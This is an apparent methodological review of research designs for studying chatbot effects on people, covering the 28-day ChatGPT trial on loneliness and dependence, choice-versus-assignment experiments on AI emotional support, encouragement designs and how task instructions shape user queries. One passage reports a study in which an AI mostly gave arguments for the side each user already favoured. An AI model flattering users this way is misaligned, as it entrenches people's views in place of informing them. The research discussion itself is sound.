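A minimum of five minutes a day changes behavior most for people who would otherwise have used ChatGPT little. Someone who normally opens it twice a month now has 28 conversations in four weeks, while someone who already talks to it for an hour every evening doesn't have to change anything. About 47% of the participants who finished the trial had been using ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week, so for the rest, roughly half, the quota was probably a large increase. The trial mainly compares different ways of spending about five minutes a day with ChatGPT.

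Concern about emotional dependence mostly involves much heavier use. Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode on the platform. For the majority of these users, most classifiers detected their cue in fewer than about 1% of conversations, but for a small number they detected it in more than half. The top tenth of trial participants by time spent would be about 98 people, or about 11 in each of the nine groups, which is too few to show whether a voice or a topic affects heavy users differently from everyone else.

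The researchers also did not randomize how much people used ChatGPT. OpenAI says the trial sought causal insights into features such as personality and mode, and into types of usage. Everyone had the same quota, and participants chose whether to exceed it. In the October revision, Fang and colleagues report that people who voluntarily used the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. This correlation is the trial's most quoted finding, but researchers could also find this kind of correlation by combining platform logs with a survey.

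The correlation is also modest. Phang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.217 between time spent and the change in socializing, so time spent accounts for less than 5% of the variation in that change. Differences in how much people socialized at the start don't explain the result. People who socialized less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (−0.09), but they also tended to improve slightly over the month (the correlation between starting score and change was −0.069). Adjusting for the starting score moves the −0.217 only to about −0.22.

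The starting score can't reflect anything that happened during the month. A participant whose relationship ended in the second week might see fewer people and talk to ChatGPT for longer, with neither change causing the other. That participant would look the same as someone whom ChatGPT had drawn away from their friends.

The quota also affected who finished. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 (39%) are in the results. The researchers removed 644 for missing daily tasks, 535 for missing the first or last survey, 102 for missing weekly surveys and 113 for using the chatbot too little or not at all, and lost the rest for other reasons. People who would rarely choose to use a chatbot were presumably the most likely to miss daily tasks, so those who remained were people willing to talk to one every day in exchange for $100.

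Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they may not stay comparable if people leave them for different reasons. Researchers removed 29 people who had been assigned a voice but typed. This took some reluctant talkers out of the voice groups, while people in the text group who would rather have talked stayed in because they had no voice mode to switch to. The effect is probably small because only 29 people were removed. The 644 who missed daily tasks are a bigger worry, because the people put off by a prompt about a treasured memory may differ from those put off by one about budgeting.

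### Adjusting for minutes and for a late baseline

Several of the results that Phang and colleagues quote compare groups "controlling for" time spent. Researchers might do this to compare a voice user with a text user who spent equally long. This is a problem here because the assignment itself changed how long people used ChatGPT. The open-ended group used it for about a minute a day more than the others, or roughly a fifth longer.

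One problem with comparing people at equal durations is that it leaves out any harm that free choice of topic causes by keeping them in the conversation longer. The comparison measures only the effect of topic apart from time, so it can't show whether free topics are worse for people overall.

The adjustment can also create a difference where none exists. Suppose a fifth of participants are having a bad month and end with a dependence score of 3, while everyone else ends with 2, regardless of topic or time spent. With supplied topics, the people having a bad month chat for eight minutes a day and the others for five. With free topics, a quarter of the others also chat for eight minutes because they enjoy it.

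| Average dependence score | Supplied topics | Free topics |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| People who chat for five minutes | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| People who chat for eight minutes | 3.0 | 2.5 |

Topic has no effect here, and the simple comparison in the first row correctly shows none. Among people who chat for eight minutes, free topics appear to lower dependence by half a point, but only because everyone in the supplied-topic group who chats that long is having a bad month, compared with half of those in the free-topic group. A regression that adjusts for minutes averages over comparisons like this one. It is safer to compare everyone assigned to one group with everyone assigned to another, and to treat time spent as a further outcome.

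The timing of the baseline causes a similar problem. The researchers measured loneliness and socializing at the start, but they first measured emotional dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, a quarter of the way through the trial. The delay may have been unavoidable, since it is hard to ask people how dependent they are on a chatbot they have barely used.

Suppose two groups both start with a dependence score of 1.2. One group's score rises to 1.6 in the first week and ends at 1.7, while the other's stays at 1.2 for a week and ends at 1.3. The groups finish 0.4 points apart. But if the baseline is measured after the first week, each group has risen by only 0.1 since then, so an analysis of change would find no difference between them. It would miss any effect that appears quickly and then levels off.

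According to Phang's summary, people who began with high dependence and problematic use improved more with the engaging voice than with text. The late baseline also complicates this finding, because the study took these starting scores after participants had used the voice or text for a week. Some of the high scores may have been a reaction to an unfamiliar mode that then wore off.

### A preference for talking to AI

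Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, analyzed a different outcome from the same trial. The paper is mainly about experiments in which people chose between a human and an AI listener, but its last study uses data from the 981 people who finished the trial. On the first and last day, these participants said whom they would choose for "venting/talking about personal issues". They could select one or more of four options: a chatbot, a human online, a human in person or no preference.

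| Topic group | Chose AI, first and last day | Chose a human, first and last day | Conversations about emotional support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% | 43.1% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% | 9.6% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% | Negligible |

After adjusting for preferences on the first day, Shi and colleagues found that both the personal and the open-ended groups moved significantly further toward AI than the non-personal group did. Only the personal group had a significantly larger decline in choosing a human than the non-personal group. Nearly three quarters of the personal group still chose a human at the end. Participants could choose more than one option, so many of those who added a chatbot may have kept choosing a human too.

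This is the clearest sign that the topic assignment affected participants at all, and it is consistent with the null result for loneliness and dependence. People can become more willing to tell ChatGPT about a problem without becoming lonelier within a month. They also may not act on that willingness. Participants reported only their preferences, and the researchers didn't record whom participants turned to.

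Shi and colleagues conclude that preferences shifted only when conversations turned personal. The trial supports part of this. The non-personal group had the same quota and modes but didn't shift, so daily use alone was not enough. The open-ended group's result is harder to explain this way. Compared with the non-personal group, the personal group moved 12.8 points further toward AI, and 43.1% of its conversations were about emotional support. If the shift were proportional to the share of such conversations, the open-ended group should have moved about 3 points further than the non-personal group, but it moved 10.7 points further. Perhaps a few personal conversations are enough, or small talk and requests for advice count as well. People may also warm to an assistant when they can talk to it about whatever they like.

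Shi and colleagues also checked which behaviors in the conversations predicted participants' later preferences. Twelve of the thirteen they examined did, including participants sharing problems and the chatbot expressing empathy. But the researchers did not assign these behaviors, so a growing preference for ChatGPT could have caused them. Someone who is warming to confiding in ChatGPT will confide in it more, and GPT-4o will respond with more empathy.

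The groups in the table also differed on the first day, when 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen AI, against 20.2% of the non-personal group. With about 327 people per group, chance would produce differences this large among the three groups only about once in 300 trials. Uneven dropout could explain the gap, if people who dislike discussing their feelings with a machine left the personal group but stayed in the non-personal one. Adjusting for the first-day answer helps, but a yes-or-no answer is a crude measure of openness to AI, and the people who stayed in the personal group may have been more inclined to move further toward it.

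Shi and colleagues call the trial "naturalistic", while Phang and colleagues list "non-natural usage" among its limitations. Both descriptions are partly right. Participants used the real product at home for a month, with no experimenter present, and could continue after the required five minutes. But a daily email told them to start, and it assigned a topic to two in three groups. Phang and colleagues expected these instructions to reduce emotional use, because most such use is voluntary and participants might have little interest in the day's topic.

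The email may have made conversations less heartfelt, but it also made personal ones far more common. Shi and colleagues cite company reports in which about 3% of conversations with general-purpose assistants involve emotional support. The share was about fourteen times as high in the personal group and about three times as high even in the open-ended group, which they consider closest to everyday use, though the classifiers differ. As in PRISM, letting participants choose their topics didn't reproduce the mix found in everyday use, perhaps here because a survey about their emotional state followed each day's chat.

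The difference matters for policy because Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, use the trial to argue for regulating general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps. They claim that people drift into emotional support while using an assistant for something else, such as drafting a tense email. They also claim that the experience then draws them toward AI and away from people, which they call "a feature of ordinary exposure".

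The trial is mainly evidence about the second claim, and it shows the effect of a daily quota that produced far more emotional conversation than ordinary exposure does. Its evidence is slightly against the first claim. The non-personal group asked a friendly assistant practical questions for a month, and almost none of its conversations became emotional. This doesn't refute the claim, because supplied questions about budgeting may offer fewer openings for emotional conversation than a real quarrel with a colleague would. But the evidence for drifting has to come from natural use, such as the discussions in an online AI companion community that the essay also cites.

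### Randomizing encouragement instead of use

To learn how the amount of use affects people, researchers have to randomize that amount, most directly by assigning different quotas, including none. This takes a lot of participants, because the effects are probably small. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people in a trial of how companion chatbots affect social life. With two equal groups, a trial of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.29 standard deviations for the difference between them, nearly twice the margin for the topic groups in the ChatGPT trial. Being paid to use a chatbot for five minutes may also affect people differently from using it for five minutes because they want to.

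An encouragement design avoids some of this. Researchers randomly offer some people a reason to use the assistant more, such as a reminder or a free upgrade, and leave everyone to decide whether, when and how to use it. They then compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who didn't. Let Y₁ and Y₀ be the average outcomes with and without the offer, and D₁ and D₀ the shares of people who use the assistant regularly. Then

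effect of use = (Y₁ − Y₀) / (D₁ − D₀)

Suppose 60% of people who get reminders use ChatGPT on most days, compared with 35% of those who don't get them. Average loneliness, on the scale from 1 to 4, is 2.05 with reminders and 2.00 without, so the reminders raised it by 0.05 points. If they did so only by getting an extra 25% of people to use ChatGPT on most days, regular use raised loneliness among those people by an average of 0.05 / 0.25, or 0.2 points.

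The result applies only to people who changed their use because of the encouragement, not to the 35% who would have used ChatGPT anyway or the 40% who ignored the reminder. The formula also depends on two assumptions that researchers can't fully check with the data. The encouragement must not make anyone use the assistant less, and it must affect the outcome only by changing use. A reminder that read "Feeling alone? Talk to ChatGPT" would violate the second assumption, because it could make people feel lonely whether or not they opened the app.

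The main drawback is a loss of precision, because dividing by 0.25 also multiplies the margin of error by four. To get the same precision as if everyone did as assigned, researchers need sixteen times as many people. With 2,000 participants and a standard deviation of 0.6 for loneliness, the estimate in the example would be 0.2 plus or minus 0.21, a range that still just includes zero.

Fang and colleagues assigned the topic groups in the ChatGPT trial at random, and the open-ended group spent about a minute a day longer with ChatGPT than the other two. The assignment doesn't work as an encouragement, because it also changed what people talked about, which breaks the second assumption. Dividing the difference in an outcome by the difference in minutes therefore wouldn't isolate the effect of a minute of use.

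This would go badly wrong with Shi's figures, because it would attribute to time an effect that mostly comes from the topic. The open-ended group moved 10.7 points further toward AI than the non-personal group, so the formula would assign about ten points to each extra daily minute. The personal and non-personal groups differed by only 0.2 minutes a day but moved apart by 12.8 points, which would give 64 points per extra daily minute.

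The quota could have served as an encouragement if the trial had included a group with the same accounts, surveys and $100 but no minimum. Researchers would have to follow up everyone they assigned, including those who missed their daily tasks, because the method relies on differences in use, and dropping people for low use removes those differences. The result would apply to people whose use the quota had raised, who are mostly light users.

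Heavy users have to be encouraged to use ChatGPT less, not more. Researchers could offer a random half of them a daily time limit, or pay them to take a week off, and apply the same formula to those who cut down. Companies are best placed to do this, since they can find heavy users and measure their time exactly. Phang and colleagues say that platform users should be told about any experiment on emotional well-being and opt in to it. The participants would therefore be volunteers who know what is being studied, and the heavy users who most want to keep talking to ChatGPT may be the least likely to sign up.

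## Assigning people what they would not have chosen

Researchers assign people at random so that self-selection can't distort a comparison. In the 28-day trial, for instance, the large gap between voice and text that appeared in ChatGPT's logs disappeared when the researchers assigned the mode. But random assignment also gives many participants something they would have turned down, and their results count toward the average. A company that plans to add an optional AI listener to its app needs to know how it affects the people who would choose to use it, whereas a randomized trial estimates the effect of requiring everyone to use it.

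Let π be the share of people who would choose AI over the alternative, and τ the average effect of getting AI instead of the alternative. Then

average effect = π · τ(choosers) + (1 − π) · τ(others)

*Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials* (Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2019) gives a version of this formula for any number of options. A trial that only assigns people to options measures the average effect, but not the separate effects on people who would choose AI and people who would not. An average gain of half a point could mean that everyone gains half a point, or that half the people would choose AI and gain two points from it while the other half would lose one.

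If people can choose whether to use AI, offering it changes results only for those who choose it. The average therefore changes by π · τ(choosers), the share of people who choose AI times its average effect on them. This can be much less than the effect of assigning AI to everyone.

### Asking for one listener and getting another

In two experiments on emotional support, Shi and colleagues estimated the effect separately for people who wanted AI and people who didn't. Participants recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month, good or bad, and wrote four or five sentences about it. The researchers asked them whether they would prefer to talk about it with an AI or another participant. About two thirds said AI (69.6% in one experiment and 63.2% in the other).

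The researchers then assigned each person a partner regardless of their answer, told them which kind it was, and had them exchange text messages for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The human listeners were other participants, who were given the same instructions as the AI to be supportive and empathetic. The analysis covers 944 people who shared an experience, of whom 429 talked to the kind of partner they hadn't chosen.

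| AI's advantage over a human listener | Among people who chose AI | Among people who chose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.72 | Not significant |
| Enjoyment | 1.09 | Not significant |
| Wish to continue | 1.15 | Not significant |
| Satisfaction | 1.22 | 0.52 |

Participants rated satisfaction, enjoyment and their wish to continue from 1 to 7, so an advantage of more than a point is large. On all four measures, AI's advantage was significantly larger among people who had chosen it. For satisfaction, most of this difference between the groups came from their ratings of AI. People who had chosen AI rated it about 0.78 points higher than people who had chosen a human did, while the two groups' ratings of human listeners differed by only about 0.08.

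Shi and colleagues conclude that AI support is better only when people choose it. The satisfaction result is an exception, although it became significant only when they combined the experiments. The other three blanks in the table are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they look. Only 328 people had chosen a human, and the satisfaction estimate for them is 0.52, plus or minus 0.40. If the other measures were about as uncertain, an advantage of 0.3 points among these people would probably have gone undetected.

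The average effect on satisfaction can depend on who takes part. The effect is 1.22 for people who would choose AI and 0.52 for people who would not. If 66% of participants would choose AI, the average effect is 0.98 (0.66 × 1.22 + 0.34 × 0.52). If 30% would, it is 0.73.

| Share who would choose AI | Gain if everyone gets AI | Gain if AI is optional |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.37 |

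Both gains are relative to everyone talking to a human stranger. The AI and each group's reaction to it are the same in both rows. A share of 30% is plausible for a different sample or question, since only 25.4% of participants in the 28-day trial said on the first day that they would choose a chatbot for personal issues. In the 30% row, the average from a randomized trial is twice the gain from offering AI as an option. The calculation assumes that τ stays the same as the share changes. When few people would choose AI, those few may be especially keen on it, which would make the effect for choosers larger.

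### Different ratings of similar replies

Shi and colleagues also used a language model to score the empathy of the AI's messages. The scores didn't differ between participants who had chosen AI and those who had chosen a human (the estimated difference was 0.0005, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.04). Preference therefore affected users' ratings but not the measured empathy of the messages. A researcher studying only how empathetically GPT-4o responds could have recruited people without asking whom they preferred, but one studying how supported people feel would have needed to ask.

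The scoring covered only empathy, so the replies could still have differed in other ways. For example, people who wanted to talk to an AI may have told it more and received more relevant answers.

The phrase "only when chosen" also suggests that being allowed to choose improves the conversation, which the experiments didn't test. Participants' choices didn't affect which partner they got, so those who got the one they wanted did so by chance. The researchers also couldn't randomize preferences. Before the conversation, people who chose AI expected a human to be 1.93 points more judgmental than an AI on a seven-point scale, while people who chose a human expected no real difference. Someone who fears a stranger's judgment would probably have liked the AI better even without being asked for a preference.

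The assignment wasn't perfectly random. A human conversation needs two people online at once, so the survey switched anyone it couldn't match within three minutes to the AI, before telling them who their partner was. A setup error in the first experiment also sent one batch of 50 people entirely to the AI, and the researchers discarded 34 of them at random to restore balance. They excluded about 23% of people from the human condition and about 11% from the AI condition. The exclusions from the human condition were mostly because a partner left, the chat malfunctioned or someone sent fewer than three messages, so they probably removed some of the worst human conversations. Shi and colleagues report that putting back everyone who had talked to their assigned partner didn't substantially change the results.

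A bigger reason for caution is how much effort the human listeners made. These paid strangers wrote about 15 words per message, while the AI wrote about 57, so some of the AI's advantage in the table may come from length alone.

### Which partner people would choose next time

After the conversation, participants said whether they would share their next significant emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The effect was about as strong among people who had first chosen AI (standardized coefficient 0.70) as among those who had first chosen a human (0.61).

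When the two groups respond alike, π hardly matters, and the average from a randomized trial is a fair estimate for both. The effect of the five-minute conversation on people's ratings depended on what they wanted, but its effect on their later preference did not. Researchers would have to check for this dependence in each outcome they measure.

Shi and colleagues interpret the 24.6-point difference mainly as a shift toward AI, but their participants' first answers suggest that more of it came from people moving away from AI after talking to a human. In the AI condition, about 68% had chosen AI beforehand and 70% did afterwards. In the human condition, the share choosing AI fell from 62% to 46%. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the before and after questions were worded slightly differently and no group went without a conversation. It does fit another of their results, that people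 who talked to a human found their partner 1.23 points less judgmental than they had expected, more than twice the improvement for AI.

### Honoring every choice

Some studies give all participants what they choose. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) showed participants two decks of cards labeled "HUMAN" and "AI". Participants imagined a situation, such as arriving at their parents' house to learn that their father had died, then picked a deck and read a reply that really came from that source. In the fourth study, participants described six situations from their own lives, chose a source for each, and later received replies to one or two of them. GPT-4o wrote the AI replies in at least three of the four studies.

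| Study | Who wrote the human replies | Share choosing a human | AI's advantage in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 to 0.84 |
| 3 | Highly rated writers and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 to 0.21 |
| 4 | Online participants | 58.4% | 0.26 |

People preferred human replies, but rated AI replies higher when they chose them. Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox". *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, describes a similar pattern across the field. The AI's advantage in ratings was much smaller in the third study, where the human writers were better, so its size depends heavily on which humans the AI is compared with.

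Participants gave these ratings only to replies from the source they had chosen. If someone chose AI after a missed promotion and a human after a bereavement, their two ratings would differ in situation as well as source. Comparing each participant with themselves doesn't remove this difference. Nobody who wanted a human reply got an AI one, so the studies can't show that people would have been better off choosing AI more often.

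Shi's experiments can test this more directly, because many people got the partner they had turned down. Those who had wanted a human didn't find AI significantly more empathetic than a human, so by that measure they would lose little by getting their choice. They may have been more satisfied with AI, though.

In the same data, comparing only people who got the listener they chose gives a satisfaction gap of 1.30 points between AI and human listeners. That is close to the effect among people who chose AI (1.22), but a third higher than the average effect (0.98). The gap happened to be close to 1.22 because people who chose AI and people who chose a human rated human listeners about equally. If people who chose a human had generally given higher ratings, the comparison would have understated the effect among people who chose AI.

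### Trials that let some people choose

Researchers can estimate a condition's effect separately for people who would have chosen it and people who would not. They can do this by recording preferences before assigning people, or by randomizing whether people may choose.

| Design | What it estimates | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a preference, then assign | Effects by stated preference | People would really choose what they say |
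| Assign some people, let others choose | Effects for choosers and others | An option works the same whether chosen or assigned |
| Ask everyone, then assign some and let others choose | Effects for choosers and others, with a check on stated preferences | An option works the same whether chosen or assigned |
| Offer access to a random group | Effect for those who accept | The offer matters only through use |

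Methods for combining choice with assignment are older than chatbots. *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs* (2026) traces them to a two-stage trial design that Rücker proposed in 1989. Gaines and Kuklinski (2011), in *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self‐Selection*, set out a version for political science. Applied to emotional support, it would randomly divide people into three groups, one that gets AI, one that gets a human and one that chooses. If Y is a group's average outcome and π is the share of the third group that picks AI, then

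τ(choosers) = (Y_choice − Y_human) / π

τ(others) = (Y_AI − Y_choice) / (1 − π)

The formulas work because random assignment gives all three groups the same mix of people. People who would choose a human get one in both the choice group and the human group, so they contribute equally to both averages. Any difference between those averages must come from people who would choose AI, and dividing it by their share gives the average effect for them. Suppose satisfaction averages 5.00 with an assigned human, 5.98 with an assigned AI and 5.81 with a free choice, and 66% choose AI. The effect is then (5.81 − 5.00) / 0.66, or about 1.2, for people who would choose AI and (5.98 − 5.81) / 0.34, or 0.5, for the others. These match Shi's estimates, but researchers using this design wouldn't need to ask the assigned groups for a preference.

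Dividing by a share makes the estimates less precise, as in an encouragement design. *Gaines and Kuklinski (2011) Estimators for Hybrid Experiments*, a software package for these calculations, includes an example about Republicans' ratings of Barack Obama. The average effect is −5.6 (standard error 5.1). The effect is −9.5 for choosers (standard error 13.1) and −3.4 for others (standard error 7.1). These figures imply that about 35% of people were choosers. If only 30% of people would choose AI, estimating the effect on them as precisely as the effect of offering the choice would take about eleven times as many participants.

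The design also assumes that an option has the same effect whether a person chose it or was assigned it. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026), which uses the same three groups to study loans, points out that the method fails if being given a choice directly affects the outcome. That seems a real risk with emotional support, because people who chose an AI may try harder to make the conversation work, and people who had to talk to one may resent it.

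Knox and colleagues reduce the guesswork by asking everyone for a preference first, then randomizing who gets to choose. They recommend asking unrelated questions in between, so that participants don't simply repeat their first answer. Researchers can then compare people who freely chose AI with people who said they wanted AI and were assigned it. If the average outcomes differ, either people don't choose what they say they would or choosing changes the outcome, but the test can't identify which.

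Stated preferences matter more when there are more than two options, such as an AI, a friend and nobody. The simple formulas no longer work, because the choice group's average mixes too many kinds of people. Knox and colleagues instead calculate the highest and lowest effects consistent with the data. They can narrow this range by assuming a limit on how much people who state a preference differ from people who act on it.

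### AI trials that record or allow choice

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) used the three-group design in a field experiment with 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. A human recruiter interviewed some applicants, an AI voice agent interviewed others, and a third group could choose between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Of the applicants assigned a human interviewer, 8.70% received an offer, compared with 9.73% of those assigned the AI.

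In the third group, 78% of applicants chose the AI, and they had lower test scores than those who chose a human. If the AI helped both kinds of applicant equally, the offer rate in this group would be about 9.5%. A rate of 9.2% would mean the gain was nearly four times as large for applicants who would have preferred a human as for those who would have preferred the AI. These cases are hard to distinguish even with an experiment this large. With three equal groups, the estimated effect for the 22% who preferred a human would be uncertain by about 2.4 percentage points either way, more than twice the average gain.

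In hiring, too, the act of choosing can change the outcome. According to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, recruiters can infer something about applicants from their choice of interviewer. If recruiters know that weaker applicants tend to choose the AI, they may judge the same interview more harshly when the applicant chose it. A study that assigns applicants to AI interviews would then overstate the benefit of AI interviews that applicants choose themselves.

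*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* recorded participants' preferences before assigning them conversations with an AI. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, on matters such as investing or sharing money. After saying which way they were leaning, they said whether they would rather discuss this decision or a later one with an AI. The researchers followed this answer for 1% of participants, which gave everyone a small reason to answer honestly. For the rest, they assigned the conversations at random.

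On average, talking to the AI brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, although the AI mostly gave arguments for the side each person already favored. If people tended to want AI for decisions where it entrenched their views, an average over assigned conversations would understate the harm in ordinary use. The researchers found no sign of this, and if anything, the AI brought people closer together on decisions they wanted to discuss with it. As in Shi's experiments, though, participants gave higher ratings to conversations they had wanted. The question asked only when people wanted to use the AI, so even someone who would never consult one had to pick a decision to discuss.

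Researchers can observe choices in a more natural setting by randomizing access. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a hospital trial, one group of patients could use a chatbot before their appointments and the other could not. Those with access used it before only 998 of 5,828 visits, or 17.1%. Younger patients, men, employed people and first-time visitors were more likely to use it.

This is an encouragement design in which nobody in the comparison group can use the chatbot. It can be used to estimate how an optional chatbot affects the patients who choose to use it, but not how the chatbot would affect the other 83%. The hospital therefore couldn't use this design to predict what would happen if the chatbot were compulsory.

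### Strangers, short conversations and stated choices

In Shi's experiments, the only human available was a stranger. Most people with a problem would rather talk to someone they know. On the first day of the 28-day trial, when the question allowed any human, 82.1% of participants included one among their choices. Both the share of people who would choose AI and the effect of talking to it therefore depend on the alternative. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Ben Tappin argues that researchers studying how chatbots affect people should compare chatbot use with whatever those people would otherwise have done. AI's advantage over a stranger in Shi's experiments is largely irrelevant to someone who would have called a friend. The experiments also lack the relevant comparison for people who would have talked to nobody, because every participant had a conversation.

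Five minutes is also too short to show whether support helps. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot*, studied repeated daily contact and found that texting a random stranger was better for loneliness than talking to a chatbot. Shi's participants were more satisfied with the AI after a single conversation. These results don't contradict each other because they concern different outcomes, but a higher rating after one chat is weak evidence of how someone will feel after a month of chats.

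Knox and colleagues cite evidence that people often misjudge or misreport what they would do, and Shi's participants had little reason to think hard about a hypothetical question. Some may have answered strategically if they suspected they would get the opposite of what they asked for. In Wenger's fourth study, by contrast, participants knew they would receive replies from the sources they chose. Researchers can also weight the random assignment by each person's stated choice. For example, people who ask for AI might have a 70% chance of getting it, while people who ask for a human have a 30% chance of getting AI. This gives people a reason to answer honestly, and researchers can still see how some of them react to what they didn't want. *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs* credits a 2023 paper by Kido with a method of this kind.

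Preferences can also vary within one person. In Wenger's fourth study, 26% of participants chose AI for three of their six situations, so the same person was a "chooser" in some situations and one of the "others" in the rest. τ(choosers) therefore describes the situations in which people want AI as much as the people themselves. The strength of a preference also matters, because someone who slightly prefers a human may react to AI differently from someone who would never confide in it. In *When Audiences Can Tune Out*, Srinivasan (2026) proposes a way to estimate effects across the whole range of willingness, though for political messages that people can decline to watch. A similar study of AI support could show how quickly the benefit falls as people become less willing to use it.

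## What participants are told about the task and the AI

Before participants in a study use an AI assistant, researchers give them a goal and a procedure, and sometimes describe the AI. Participants can still choose their own words, so the study may look unscripted even though its instructions shape much of what they type.

### A goal: stumping a robot

The instruction to stump a smart robot, which de Vries and colleagues criticize, comes from a dataset of questions about pictures. For *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) wanted questions harder than "What color is the cat?" In pilot studies, they asked people for questions that a toddler, an alien or a smart robot would have trouble answering, and judged that the robot version drew the most interesting and diverse ones. In the final instructions, they described a robot that could already name objects and recognize scenes and expressions,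 and told workers, "Your task is to stump this smart robot!" Workers also had to ask something that anyone looking at the picture could easily answer. The workers wrote about 760,000 questions.

The pilots are the clearest evidence that the goal changed the questions, because only the imagined listener differed, but the researchers gave no figures. *Measuring Machine Intelligence Through Visual Question Answering* (2016) adds only that the questions for the robot were more difficult as well as more diverse. Such questions suited a test of computer vision, and *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016) suggests that the challenge also kept workers interested and so improved the data. But someone who needs help from an AI has no reason to look for questions it can't answer.

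Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018), in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, collected questions from blind people who actually needed help. Users of a phone app took a picture and recorded a spoken question about it, such as whether a foundation contained sunscreen or what temperature an oven was set to. The most common question was "What is this?" The questions were about as long as those in earlier datasets, but 28.63% could not be answered from the picture, often because it was blurred or did not show the object.

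The researchers tested three models trained on a later version of VQA. These models scored about 14% on the blind users' questions, and about 47% after further training on VizWiz. Human answers scored 75% by the same measure. Models trained only on VizWiz also reached about 47%, so training on the questions written to stump a robot had added almost nothing. These scores are from 2018 and are a poor guide to current models, but the breakdown for one model helps explain the mismatch.

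| Kind of question | Share of VizWiz | Accuracy after training on VQA | Accuracy after further training on VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | 34.6% | 7.0% | 78.1% |
| Yes or no | 4.8% | 59.8% | 67.5% |
| Number | 1.7% | 4.5% | 22.0% |
| Other | 58.9% | 14.2% | 27.5% |

This breakdown counts somewhat more questions as unanswerable than the 28.63% above. Multiplying each gain by its share of the questions shows that about three quarters of the improvement came from learning to recognize unanswerable questions. VQA's instruction had excluded these by requiring questions that anyone could easily answer, and that requirement may have done more damage than the challenge to stump the robot.

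Even so, the instruction to stump a robot wasn't the only cause. Sighted workers looking at clear photographs from the web would rarely have asked unanswerable questions even without it. The models were also limited to the 3,000 most common answers in VQA, and only 824 of those were among the 3,000 most common in VizWiz. To isolate the instruction's effect, researchers would have to show the same photographs to two similar groups and ask only one to stump a robot.

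### A procedure: answering first or going straight to the AI

For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) recruited 650 people in the United States to answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of language models. Each person answered a few questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to attempt each of the nine questions themselves before consulting the chatbot, while the others went straight to it. They suspected that attempting the question first would make people use the chatbot less naturally.

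The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the last column, the model received the full question and options and could answer in its own words.

| Model and subject | Person alone | Answer first, then AI | Straight to AI | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, elementary math | 78 | 90 | 92 | 99 |
| GPT-4o, high school math | 41 | 73 | 70 | 85 |
| GPT-4o, college math | 28 | 52 | 52 | 73 |
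| GPT-4o, physics | 55 | 84 | 84 | 97 |
| GPT-4o, moral scenarios | 73 | 78 | 79 | 72 |
| Llama, elementary math | 81 | 90 | 86 | 88 |
| Llama, high school math | 45 | 64 | 62 | 64 |
| Llama, college math | 40 | 48 | 46 | 41 |
| Llama, physics | 46 | 73 | 67 | 62 |
| Llama, moral scenarios | 79 | 74 | 72 | 49 |

Whether people answered on their own first or went straight to the AI made little difference to their accuracy. Averaged over the five subjects, people with GPT-4o scored about 75% either way. People with Llama scored about 70% when they answered first and 67% when they didn't, but that difference is uncertain by about six points in either direction. Answering first also lets researchers compare each person's answers before and after the chat. After talking to the AI, people corrected 54% of their wrong answers and abandoned 10% of their right ones.

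The instructions given to the model mattered more than the order given to people. When Chang and colleagues showed GPT-4o five worked examples and told it to reply with a single letter, its average score fell from about 85% to 69%. People using GPT-4o therefore scored ten points below the model alone without those instructions, but nearly seven points above it with them. A researcher who had run only the single-letter test would have concluded that people improve on GPT-4o's answers.

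The choice of model also mattered less once people were involved. GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points when the models answered freely by themselves, but by only nine points among people who went straight to the AI and five among those who gave their own answer first. The drop from 25 points is large, but the difference between nine and five could easily be chance.

Some of the difference between people's scores and the model's may come from the rules meant to ensure effort. Participants had to send at least one message per question, and the researchers warned that they would flag conversations that contained only something like "hi". They also disabled copying and pasting, so everyone had to retype or paraphrase the question. Only 34% of conversations resembled a benchmark test, in which the user states the question almost exactly, the model answers and the user submits that answer.

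The researchers looked at more than 300 conversations in which people got a question wrong that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations. In 69%, the participant's opening request wasn't a near-exact restatement of the question. Like the participants who role-played patients in Bean's study, people often left out something the model needed.

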